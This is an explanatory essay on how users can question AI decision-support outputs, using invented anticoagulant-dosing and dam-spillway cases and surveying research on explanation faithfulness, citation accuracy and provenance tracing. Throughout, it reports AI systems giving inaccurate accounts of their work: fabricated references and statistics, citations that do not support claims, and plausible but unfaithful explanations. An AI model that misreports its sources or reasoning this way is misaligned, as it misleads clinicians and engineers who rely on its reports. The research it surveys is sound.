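# Questioning AI Outputs in Safety-Critical Decision Support: Data Provenance, Assumptions and Confidence

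## What does it mean to question an AI output before acting on it?

A decision support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. Hospitals have used such systems for decades, for example to warn pharmacists that two drugs interact or to suggest diagnoses for a physician to narrow down. Air traffic controllers, intelligence analysts and military commanders use similar tools. The work is safety-critical when a wrong decision can kill or injure people or do other grave harm, and the person using the system is often the last check before that harm.

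Interrogation means that a user questions a single output to decide whether to act on it. In an audit or validation study, by contrast, specialists examine the whole system, often months before or after anyone uses it. A physician who interrogates a dose recommendation is checking one number for one patient and may have only a minute to do it.

Many useful questions about an AI output concern its provenance, assumptions or confidence. Provenance is the record of which data the output came from, how old they are, and what happened to them before they were used. An assumption is a claim that the output relies on but the supplied data do not establish. Confidence is the system's stated or computed estimate of the chance that its output is correct. A confidence figure helps only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches the system's accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers given at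 80% confidence are correct.

### An invented case

In an invented case, an AI assistant in a hospital's prescribing software recommends a full dose of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, for an 82-year-old patient who weighs 70 kg. The patient has nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, and takes no drug that interacts with apixaban. To assess kidney function, the assistant used a blood creatinine level of 1.2 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear, so a rising level suggests they are working less well. The blood sample is three months old, and the on-screen recommendation shows no date.

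Anyone can check the dose rule in the US label for apixaban (brand name Eliquis). The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2025) recommends 5 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation, reduced to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients with at least two of three characteristics: age 80 or more, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. The Australian label, MedsInfo's *Eliquis PI*, has the same rule, with the creatinine threshold given as 133 µmol/L. The rule applies only to atrial fibrillation. For a clot in a deep vein, the US label recommends 10 mg twice daily for the first week, whatever the patient's age.

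Our patient meets only the age criterion, so on the figures supplied, 5 mg is the right dose and the assistant has applied the rule correctly. But the figures don't show whether her creatinine is still 1.2, and because she already meets one criterion, a rise to 1.5 would halve the dose. The label warns of serious and potentially fatal bleeding, while too small a dose could leave her less protected against stroke. If the recommendation is wrong, the cause is an outdated creatinine value, which checking the rule would not reveal.

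### How a rule-based program accounted for itself

Programmers faced these questions long before language models existed. In the 1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised on bacterial infections by applying if–then rules its builders collected from experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues revised from a 1977 paper, describes how a physician could use two commands, WHY and HOW, to question the program during a consultation.

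In a worked example, MYCIN prompts the physician to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. She types WHY, and the program prints its current goal of determining the organism's category, followed by the rule it is trying to apply. The organism already meets three of the rule's conditions because it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the infection also began outside the hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. When she types WHY again, the program prints the larger goal of identifying the organism. Typing HOW shows where a finding came from. For the finding about oxygen, the program prints the rule that produced it, with a weight of 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so [question 11]."

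MYCIN could do this because it kept a record as it ran, which its builders called the history tree. Each node held a goal, any question the program had asked the physician, the rules it had tried, and whether each rule had succeeded or why it had failed. Small routines produced the replies by filling in templates from the tree and the rules themselves, so unless there was a programming error, a reply had to match what the program had done.

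WHY and HOW thus gave partial answers on provenance and confidence. HOW led back to a rule or to the physician's own entry. The 0.8 was a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly to believe the conclusion if the rule's conditions definitely held, but it came from the experts' judgement, not from a count of cases. The program also kept no record of what lay behind the physician's entries, so "You said so" would have been a true reply even if the physician had typed in a stale laboratory result. Nor did a rule include its medical grounds. Clancey argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that the links between findings and hypotheses are condensed models of disease, and that only that deeper knowledge can support them. A physician who typed WHY could see which rule the program was using but had to look elsewhere to judge whether to believe it.

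### What a generative model returns instead

A generative model produces new content, such as text, instead of choosing from a fixed set of outputs. A large language model does this by using all the text so far to compute how probable each possible next word fragment is, picking one, and repeating. When the physician asks why it recommended 5 mg, the model adds its earlier answer and her question to that text and generates an explanation in the same way. This process does not require the model to look up the computation behind its first answer, and there is no history tree in which to look it up. The explanation is therefore open to the same errors as the recommendation.

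At the opposite extreme, a fixed risk score adds points for age, weight and laboratory values. The sum explains the score, and anyone can redo it on paper. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts simple models of this sort, such as linear regressions and small decision trees, with language models, whose inner workings people do not understand. It lists this opacity as one of the obstacles to using language models in safety-critical tasks.

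So a physician who asks a generative assistant to explain its output may receive any of three things, and a fluent paragraph can combine them with no clear boundary between them.

A record shows what happened. Ordinary software around the model can log which creatinine value it fetched, from which database, and with what date. Many assistants depend on retrieval, which means fetching documents or records and giving them to the model to use. A retrieval log is a record in MYCIN's sense, but unlike MYCIN's record, it shows only what the model received, not what the model did with it.

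A justification is an argument that the reader can check against evidence. For example, a patient should get the full 5 mg dose because the label requires two criteria for a reduced dose and the patient meets only one. Whether this argument is correct depends on the label and the patient's chart, not on whether a pharmacist, a student or a language model wrote it, or on whether it helped produce the recommendation.

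A model may also explain its reasoning, for example, "I weighed the patient's age against her kidney function and judged the bleeding risk acceptable." The physician has no way to check this explanation at the bedside. The chain of thought, which is the text a language model writes before its final answer, is a special case because it can influence that answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether it reports what actually drove the answer.

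In the apixaban case the justification is flawless. The weakness shows up in the record.

### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

An explanation of an AI output can be plausible, meaning that it convinces its reader, without being faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish the two. In one of their examples, developers add a component that writes explanations and train it on explanations written by people. This training rewards text that resembles a good human explanation, so it favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. They also imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons, and assumes the reasons are the model's. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case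 scenario" in this situation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because an explanation can be plausible even when the model is wrong.

Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning just by reading it closely. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that someone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility instead. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the words that an explanation marks as decisive and checking whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models, so measuring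 faithfulness remains an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any explanation would pass a strict test, since every explanation simplifies. They proposed asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

An explanation may look just as good when the output is wrong, and *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) argues that this makes the error harder to detect. Some data on language models are consistent with this. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 model responses to decision problems, many of them naval, such as whether an approaching object counts as a ship under the operating procedures. On five-point scales, the responses averaged between 3.4 and 4.2 for plausibility, actionability and support for comprehension, but 2.43 for grounding transparency, which covers whether a response conveys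 its assumptions, sources or reasoning. However, the raters agreed poorly with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.13 for grounding transparency and at most 0.23 for the other measures. The gap between the averages is suggestive, but the individual scores are not very reliable.

A faithful explanation does not make an output correct, either. The apixaban assistant could accurately explain how it reached 5 mg, and the dose would still be based on a three-month-old blood test.

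### Trust and reliance

People often use "trust" for both a state of mind and an act. *Explainability of Large Language Models* defines trust as the willingness of end users to adopt a system and believe its conclusions. Reliance is the user's act of accepting or rejecting the output. Trust and reliance do not always match. A physician at the end of a night shift may accept a recommendation she distrusts because she does not have time to check it.

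Overreliance means accepting outputs that are wrong. A user who rejects everything would score perfectly if we counted only wrong acceptances, so a better measure is the acceptance gap, which is the share of correct outputs a user accepts minus the share of wrong outputs they accept. Suppose a physician accepts 90% of correct recommendations and 60% of wrong ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. If the vendor adds explanations and the figures rise to 95% and 80%, her gap shrinks to 15 points. She accepts more recommendations and may well report more trust, but she has become worse at telling good advice from bad.

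Trust in a system is warranted when it depends on how trustworthy the system actually is, and so would fall if the system were worse. Operational trust is the readiness of trained users to act on a system's outputs in its intended conditions. An organisation that fields a system needs operational trust, and may be tempted to build it whether or not it is warranted. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) insist that helping users trust a system appropriately differs from helping them trust it more, but they observe that commercial product teams often worry about users who trust too little and want explanations to improve adoption.

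An explanation can produce warranted trust even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system that explains its outputs by highlighting random content words in the input when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided, but users find the content words more convincing, accept those answers more often, and perform better. An unfaithful explanation can thus widen the gap between how often users accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, provided that it looks better when the system is right. That may be all a physician needs when deciding on a dose, but it is useless to a judge, who must know the grounds of a decision.

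### What intelligence analysts owe their readers

The same questions arise when the adviser is human. In October 2002, before the 2003 war, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes that turned out to be badly wrong. A research paper from the US National Intelligence University (NIU) counts it among the estimates that stated confidence levels without explaining them. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to pass a 2004 law requiring evaluators to check whether analysts properly express uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203 put the requirement into practice in 2007. Its successor, *Analytic Standards* (2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), binds analysts across the US intelligence agencies.

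The directive sets nine standards of tradecraft, and the first three closely match provenance, confidence and assumptions. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, which may include the "age and continued currency of information." They must express uncertainty and explain its causes. They must also distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. The directive defines an assumption as a supposition used to frame or support an argument. Analysts should state an assumption when it is the linchpin of the argument or bridges a key gap in the information, and should explain what follows if it proves false.

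The directive ties its terms for likelihood to seven probability bands. "Likely", for example, means 55–80%, and "very likely" means 80–95%. It distinguishes the likelihood of an event from confidence, which concerns how good the basis for the judgement is, and forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence. AI researchers generally use "confidence" for something closer to the directive's likelihood. In the apixaban case, if an assistant displays "95% confident", the physician cannot tell whether the figure accounts for the state of the evidence or only the application of the rule. An analyst trained on Directive 203 would have to tell her in separate sentences that the dose is very likely right and that the judgement rests on one old test.

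### The questions users put to AI systems

Liao and colleagues compiled the best-known list of what people ask. They first identified the user questions that each technique of explainable AI (XAI) could answer, XAI being the field that tries to make the workings of AI models understandable. They added questions about a model's data, outputs and performance. Then they interviewed 20 designers and user-experience researchers at IBM about what users of their products wanted to know. These products included clinical decision support, medical imaging and supply-chain tools. Of the 170 user questions collected, 124 fitted the nine categories of the resulting question bank, 22 did not generalise to AI products, and 24 yielded five further forms of question. The table gives the nine categories, each with a version for the invented case.

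| Category | What the user wants to know | In the apixaban case |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What data the model learned from | Did the training data include patients over 80? |
| Output | What the output means and how to use it | Does "full dose" mean 5 mg twice daily? |
| Performance | How accurate or reliable the model is | How often are its apixaban doses right? |
| How | The model's overall logic | What rule does it apply to all patients? |
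| Why | The reasons for this output | Why 5 mg for her? |
| Why not | The reasons against another output | Why not 2.5 mg? |
| What if | The effect of a changed input | What if she weighed 58 kg? |
| How to be that | The smallest change that gives another output | What would bring the dose down to 2.5 mg? |
| How to still be this | The changes that leave the output as it is | How much weight could she lose and stay on 5 mg? |

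The interviews also show why users question outputs. The designer of a supply-chain tool explained that users need to know why a delivery is predicted to be late so they can decide what to do next. They can't do anything about the weather, but a phone call may fix a smaller problem. A designer of clinical software reported that doctors dislike explanations of the system's rationale, which amount to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it." The designer's team had more success presenting the published evidence the way a doctor would search for it. In the terms used above, the doctors wanted a justification and had little use for an account of how the model works. The supply-chain designer also objected to numbers given without explanation, calling a 67% confidence figure a "stupid and hard to use metric."

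The question bank is limited as evidence because it relies on designers' second-hand reports of users' questions, all the designers worked for one company, and the reports predate the widespread use of chat assistants. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned the bank into a design procedure that pairs each kind of question with suitable techniques, and tried it on a tool that predicts adverse events in healthcare. Designers using this procedure could leave out questions that no technique could answer, but a language model in a chat window removes the pairing and returns a fluent reply to any question, whether or not the reply has any support.

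Most of the nine questions miss the problem with the apixaban assistant. If the physician asks "Why 5 mg?", the assistant gives the two-of-three rule, correctly applied. "How often are its doses right?" may get an excellent and truthful figure. "What would bring the dose down?" comes closer, because a good answer names the creatinine and may lead the physician to check it. But Input, in Liao and colleagues' scheme, means the data that trained the model, and none of the nine categories covers the age of the patient's data. A question about provenance would expose the weakness: "Which creatinine result did you use, and when was the sample taken?" The physician should want the answer from the laboratory record, because a date that the model generates rather than retrieves could also be wrong.

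## Can the system show which data its answer came from?

How much a system can show about the data behind an answer depends on where that data entered it. For example, a hospital's laboratory system can confirm which creatinine result the apixaban assistant used. Other parts of an answer's provenance have no such record, so the user gets an estimate or the model's own account instead.

In another invented case, a storm is approaching, and the engineer on duty at a dam asks an AI assistant whether to open the spillway gates early. The assistant's answer draws on four layers of data. Its software fetches the reservoir level from the 06:00 gauge reading, searches the dam's files for the operating manual and inspection reports, and runs a separate program that forecasts how much water will flow in. A language model, which was trained on an enormous body of text before anyone at the dam used it,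 then writes the answer.

| Layer | In the dam case | What software can log exactly | What anyone can only estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case data | The reservoir level | Each value, where it came from and when | How much each value affected the answer |
| Retrieved documents | The manual and the inspection reports | Which passages the search returned, in which version | Which passages the model drew on |
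| Tools and transformations | The inflow forecast, a conversion of units, a summary of a long report | Each call to a program, with its inputs and output | Whether a summary written by a model kept the meaning, and how much each output mattered |
| Training data | Texts about dams and floods | The files the developer trained the model on | Which of those texts, if any, led to this answer |

Like the hospital assistant's retrieval log, these records show which data reached the model but not how the model used it. Engineers can also record the numbers in the model's internal computation, but they cannot tell which inputs mattered just by reading them. A log also does not show whether an input was wrong, such as a reading from a stuck gauge.

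Exact logs are still worth having. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied research agents, programs that use language models to search the web repeatedly and write a report with citations. They used each agent's log to list every web address it had retrieved, then discarded any citation to an address not on the list. This check doesn't require anyone to interpret a text, and an ordinary assistant could run it before showing an answer.

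Training data are the hardest layer to see. Even if a developer keeps a full list of the files it used, outsiders can rarely inspect those files. Some laws require a summary of data sources, but the engineer could not use it to find where one sentence came from.

### A standard vocabulary for provenance

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a common vocabulary for provenance records in 2013 under the name PROV. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a gauge reading, a document or an answer. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility for an activity or an entity. Part of the record for the dam might look like this:

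| PROV statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used(forecast run, gauge reading) | The forecast run took the 06:00 reading as input |
| wasGeneratedBy(inflow forecast, forecast run) | The run produced the forecast |
| wasAssociatedWith(forecast run, dam operator) | The company that operates the dam was responsible for the run |
| used(answer writing, inflow forecast) | The language model received the forecast |
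| wasGeneratedBy(answer, answer writing) | That step produced the answer |
| wasDerivedFrom(answer, inflow forecast) | The answer depends on the forecast |

The engineer can follow the statements backwards from the answer to the gauge reading and see that the reading is now several hours old. Software can write the first five lines directly from its log, but not the last, which states derivation. PROV treats derivation as a separate claim because an activity can use one entity and produce another that does not depend on it. A programmer can establish derivation for the forecasting program by reading the code, but the log shows only what the language model used. If an interface lists everything the model received under the heading "Sources", it presents the answer as derived from all of it, without evidence.

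### How a citation gets into an answer

Most assistants show provenance through citations. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026) describes the usual set-up for retrieval in medical question answering. Software divides the source texts into chunks and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It also converts the user's question into an embedding, fetches the chunks whose embeddings are closest to it, and adds them to the model's input, usually with labels. The model then writes its answer, generating the labels the same way it generates the words, and the interface turns each label into a link.

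Other systems add citations after the model has written its answer, using a second search to look for documents that agree with it. A model with no retrieval writes authors, titles and web addresses the same way it writes any other text.

A citation can fail because the source does not exist, because the source does not support the claim, or because the model added the source after answering. Each failure needs a different test, and the tests get harder in that order.

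### Sources that do not exist

Early chatbots often invented references. *Accuracy of Chatbots in Citing Journal Articles* (2023) reports that 159 of 162 journal articles cited by GPT-3.5 were fake, as were 53 of 257 cited by GPT-4. *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests* (2025) could confirm the existence of only 60 of the 162 references that a GPT-4 chat tool included, unprompted, in its answers to clinical questions.

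Retrieval largely prevents fabricated citations when the system draws on a well-maintained collection. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence, a retrieval-based clinical assistant, returned in response to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated, but did not test whether the references supported the assistant's clinical claims.

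Models and agents also cite web pages that probably never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to open the web addresses that ten models and agents had cited. When an address failed, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. A copy showed that the page had once existed, and if there was none, they classed the address as hallucinated, meaning that the model had probably made it up. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of addresses were classed as hallucinated. Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that block automated visitors, but the method can also overcount, because it classes a real page as hallucinated if the page failed to open and the archive never captured it.

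The two research agents in the study had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for eight models with simpler web search. Much of the gap is due to Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the simpler systems. In a second set of questions, written by experts in 32 fields, medicine was among the worst fields for dead links of either sort. On the medical questions, 17.4% of the addresses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to open, compared with 7.1% of those from GPT-5.1 and 5.3% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

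This failure is easy to repair. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether an address opens and looks it up in the archive, then let them correct their own citations. The share of addresses that failed to open fell below 1% for all three. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, called the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

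A working link tells the reader nothing about whether the page supports the sentence next to it. Researchers measure support with two figures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Suppose the assistant at the dam gives this answer, with its citations lettered A to F:

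| Statement | Citations | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The dam went into service in 1968. | A | Yes |
| Its spillway can pass 2,000 cubic metres of water a second. | B | Yes |
| Contractors repaired the spillway in 2019. | C, D | C yes; D concerns another dam |
| The last inspection found no seepage. | E | Yes |
| The reservoir is 91% full. | F | No; F gives no water level |

Citations support four of the five statements, so recall is 80%. Four of the six citations support their statement, so precision is 67%.

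Both figures can mislead. The one unsupported statement, the water level, counts no more than the year the dam opened, although it matters most to an engineer deciding about the gates. If the assistant dropped citation F, precision would rise to 4/5, or 80%, without improving the answer. Recall would stay the same if the scorer counts a claim that needs a citation and has none as a failure, as the scoring instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) specify.

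A source can support a claim and still not be good enough to act on. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) distinguishes whether a source exists and supports the specific claim from whether it is adequate for the user's situation, which depends on things like its date and the population it studied. For example, inspection report E may be ten years old even if it supports its statement word for word.

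The standard measurement for medical answers is SourceCheckup, an automated test by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), a preprint by the same team, describes how it works. GPT-4 reads a medical web page, such as one from the Mayo Clinic, and writes a question about it. The model under test answers with sources. GPT-4 then splits the answer into single medical statements, software downloads every source, and GPT-4 judges whether each source supports each statement. To check these judgments, three US-licensed doctors scored 284 pairs of statement and source. GPT-4's judgments matched the doctors' majority view 88% of the time, a higher rate than the doctors' average agreement with one another.

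In the published version, which covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their own sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one unsupported statement. Longer answers are less likely to be fully supported because they contain more statements. If each statement had a 95% chance of support, independently of the others, a ten-statement answer would be fully supported only 60% of the time. However, the test is lenient about citation placement, because the preprint's method passes a statement if any source in the response supports it, even one the model attached to a different sentence.

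In a comparable test of commercial legal products, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) put more than 200 questions to three research tools that retrieve from legal publishers' own databases, and to GPT-4 without retrieval. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4 on 43%. Retrieval helped, but far less than lawyers might expect from the makers' advertising, which had presented these products as a cure for invented cases. Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, so its lower hallucination rate partly reflects how seldom it gave a complete answer.

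Most citation checks would miss one error from that study. Asked about the standard for judging abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The case is real and does set out that test, so a lawyer who opened it to check the answer would have found that the two matched.

### Research agents in 2026

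Research agents read far more than a single search returns, but they still often cite pages that don't support the facts they state. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents on queries drawn from a pool of 130. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the share of cited facts that the page supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A user who clicks a link and skims the page will usually be reassured, often about a fact the page doesn't support.

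Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times the agent could call its search tools. When they raised the limit from 2 calls to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links remained live and relevant. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload. But an agent allowed more searches may also make more claims, and more specific ones that are harder to support, so we can't conclude from these figures that more searching makes the same claim less reliable.

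The scoring method may explain some of the low scores. A language model judged whether the sources supported the statements, and the researchers checked only 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand. Their software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the citation was not meant to cover.

Hirsch and colleagues tested three open-source systems on 20 research tasks to find the step at which claims lose the support of their sources. In these systems, one language model typically reads the retrieved pages, another turns the extracts into notes, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The researchers then used each system's log to compare what every component wrote with what it had received. Components that summarised one document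 at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled sentences, but when AI-Q's search component summarised all the results of a query together, 62% of its sentences had a mistake.

Systems with similar recall can fail in very different ways. Most of MS-Agent's final errors were in the citations themselves, and some reports cited the system's internal notes instead of the original pages, so readers cannot check claims that may well be true. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and attributed them to real sources.

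On a larger set of 50 tasks, AI-Q's recall rose from about 65% to 70% when the researchers gave the orchestrator extracts from the pages instead of another model's notes. A one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information raised recall equally well. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so either gain in recall could be due to chance. Precision rose from 88% to 94% with the extracts. These results fit the advice to keep few rewriting steps between a source and its reader. The automated judge used to measure them matched human labels on 76% of 50 test sentences, which is good enough to compare components but not to certify a report.

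### Citations attached afterwards

The remaining failure can occur even when the citation is correct. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. A model that has learned from its training data that Berlin is the capital of Germany may write "Berlin" and then cite whichever retrieved page mentions it. The reader sees the same sentence and link as if the model had taken the answer from the page. The paper calls this post-rationalization, and systems that search for citations after writing the answer do it by design.

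They tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents, to see whether this also happens when a model writes its answer and citations together. They collected its cited answers to questions that people had typed into a search engine. They took a short cited statement from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted it at the end of a different document, where it made no sense. Then they asked the question again with the altered document among the sources. When the altered document was a random one, the model cited it for the planted words in 12% of the cases in which it made the same statement again. The figure was 57% for relevant documents that the model had not cited before and 55% for documents that it had cited for something else.

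The paper's abstract overstates this result as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". The 57% is how often one model failed the planted traps, not how often its ordinary citations are unfaithful. The experiment shows that Command R+ often cites a document because the document contains matching words. It does not show that the answer came from memory, since the model could have taken the fact from the right document and then also cited the wrong one.

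A more direct test, which Wallat and colleagues describe but did not run, is to change the relevant information in the cited document and see whether the answer changes. At the dam, someone could edit a copy of the operating manual so that it gives the spillway flow as 1,400 cubic metres a second instead of 2,000, then ask the assistant again. If it now answers 1,400, the figure came from the edited passage. If it still answers 2,000 and cites the manual, the figure came from another document or the training data.

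The tester has to ask several times with each version, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Removing the passage is a weaker test than altering it, because an unchanged answer does not prove that the model had ignored the passage. If two documents both give the capacity, removing either one may not change the answer even though the model used both. A model may also use the passage when it is there but rely on what it learned in training when it is not.

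It is debatable whether any of this matters to the user. An engineer who finds the figure in the manual is justified in using it, regardless of how the model arrived at it. Wallat and colleagues reply that documents in law and medicine are often too complex to check quickly, so the reader relies on the model having used them properly. The source of the model's answer also matters when documents change. If the operator lowers the rated capacity after a crack appears and updates the manual, an assistant that takes the figure from the manual will give the new one. An assistant that answers from memory will keep giving the old figure with a link to the new manual, and only someone who opens the link will notice.

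### Tracing an answer to training data

When an answer comes from the training data, the retrieval log does not record its source. Researchers have tried two ways of tracing such answers, one of which is to search the training data for matching text. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public. Within seconds, it finds long stretches of the model's output that appear word for word in the training data, favours those least likely to occur by chance, and displays the documents that contain them.

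An exact match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that this document caused the answer. A common sentence may appear in thousands of documents, and the model may have learned the fact from a paraphrase or from a text in another language that the search can't match. OLMoTrace's developers warn against reading the matches as causes of the output or as citations that support it. If the assistant repeats a sentence about spillways from a discarded draft manual, OLMoTrace could show the engineer that the draft was in the training data, but the model might have written the same sentence without it.

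Influence functions address the causal question. Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They estimate how an answer would have changed if one training document had counted slightly more. The direct way to find out would be to train the model again with that change, which is far too expensive to repeat for every document. The estimate for a document *z* and an answer *a* is

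influence(*z*, *a*) ≈ −∇log *p*(*a*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *L*(*z*) is the model's error on the document. Its gradient, ∇*L*(*z*), shows how training on the document shifts the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. The matrix *H* measures how much such a shift would raise the model's error on the rest of the training data. The gradient of log *p*(*a*) shows which shifts would make the answer more probable. A large positive result means giving the document more weight would have made this answer more likely.

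The derivation assumes that training has reached a stable minimum of the error, which is not true of large language models. *H* is also so large that researchers have to approximate it. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this for models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). In the larger models, the most influential texts were often related to the answer by theme but shared few of its words, which is direct evidence that a search for matching text can miss influential texts. These results are still estimates, and the methods need access to the model and its training data, so clinicians and engineers cannot use them to check an answer from a commercial assistant.

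### Filtered decision logs

*Visible Reasoning* (Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Amazon Web Services, concerns the tools layer and is meant for ordinary users. It describes filtered decision logs, shown in a panel beside an assistant's answer. Each log gives a short rationale and lists the tool outputs the assistant received, ranked by a score from 0 to 1 and labelled high, medium or low. The user can exclude a source and run the assistant again.

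The score does not come from the model that wrote the answer. Separate software reads the log, computes embeddings, and combines four measures:

score = 0.40 × similarity to the final answer + 0.30 × average similarity to the model's intermediate text + 0.20 × share of intermediate steps with similarity above 0.30 + 0.10 × closeness in the log

This makes the score reproducible, but three of the four measures assess similarity between texts, so the score has the same weakness as a match in the training data. The paper acknowledges that the scores are "not causal attribution", and its own examples show how little they can mean. In one, an assistant recommends a career to a fictional student, and a social-media profile ranks first with a score of 0.74. The log contained no intermediate text for that source, so the software weighted similarity to the answer at 0.80 and closeness at 0.20. The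 similarity was 0.68 and the closeness was the maximum of 1, which gives 0.80 × 0.68 + 0.20 = 0.74. A source in the same position with no similarity to the answer would still score 0.20. In an investment example, the four sources scored 0.70, 0.68, 0.67 and 0.66, and the paper cites this near-tie as evidence that company fundamentals, not news, drove the recommendation.

Excluding a source and running the assistant again is a better idea, because users can run the removal test themselves. When the researchers excluded the social-media profile, the recommendation changed from policy analyst to data scientist. In all three scenarios, removing the top-ranked source changed the answer more than removing the bottom-ranked one. This is some evidence for the ranking, but the three scenarios were invented, the tools were simulated, and the researchers used only one model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

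Anbalagan and colleagues tested the panel in guided sessions with 50 participants, half of them software and AI professionals and half computing students. When asked whether the ranked evidence had helped them understand and trust the recommendation, 46 gave a thumbs-up. The study had no comparison group without the panel and did not measure whether participants rejected more of the wrong recommendations, so it shows that they liked the panel but not whether source passages help readers find errors. The researchers list a controlled comparison with an ordinary interface as future work, but they plan to measure trust, understanding and how easily users can act on the information, not error detection.

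## Can it say what it assumed?

A log can show the physician that the creatinine result behind the 5 mg recommendation is three months old. It can't show her that the recommendation relies on the patient's kidneys working as well today as they did then, because no one recorded that anywhere. It is an assumption, and she has to find it before she can question it. Assumptions can enter a recommendation in several ways:

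| Type of assumption | How it could enter the apixaban case |
|---|---|
| A default in place of a missing input | The chart has no medication list, and the assistant proceeds as if the patient takes no interacting drug |
| Old data taken as current | The creatinine from three months ago stands in for today's |
| A patient or place taken to resemble the training population | A hospital in Sydney uses an assistant trained mostly on US medical texts |
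| One reading of an ambiguous request | The physician asks for "the dose to prevent clots", and the assistant takes her to mean atrial fibrillation |
| A false premise accepted from the user | The physician writes that anyone over 80 needs the lower dose and asks only how often to give it |

Each of these can change the dose. The FDA label halves a 5 mg dose for a patient who also takes ketoconazole, itraconazole or ritonavir. "Preventing clots" could mean 5 mg for atrial fibrillation or 2.5 mg after a hip replacement. The Australian label, from MedsInfo, rules out apixaban for patients with severe kidney impairment, while the FDA label's only contraindications are active bleeding and severe hypersensitivity to the drug.

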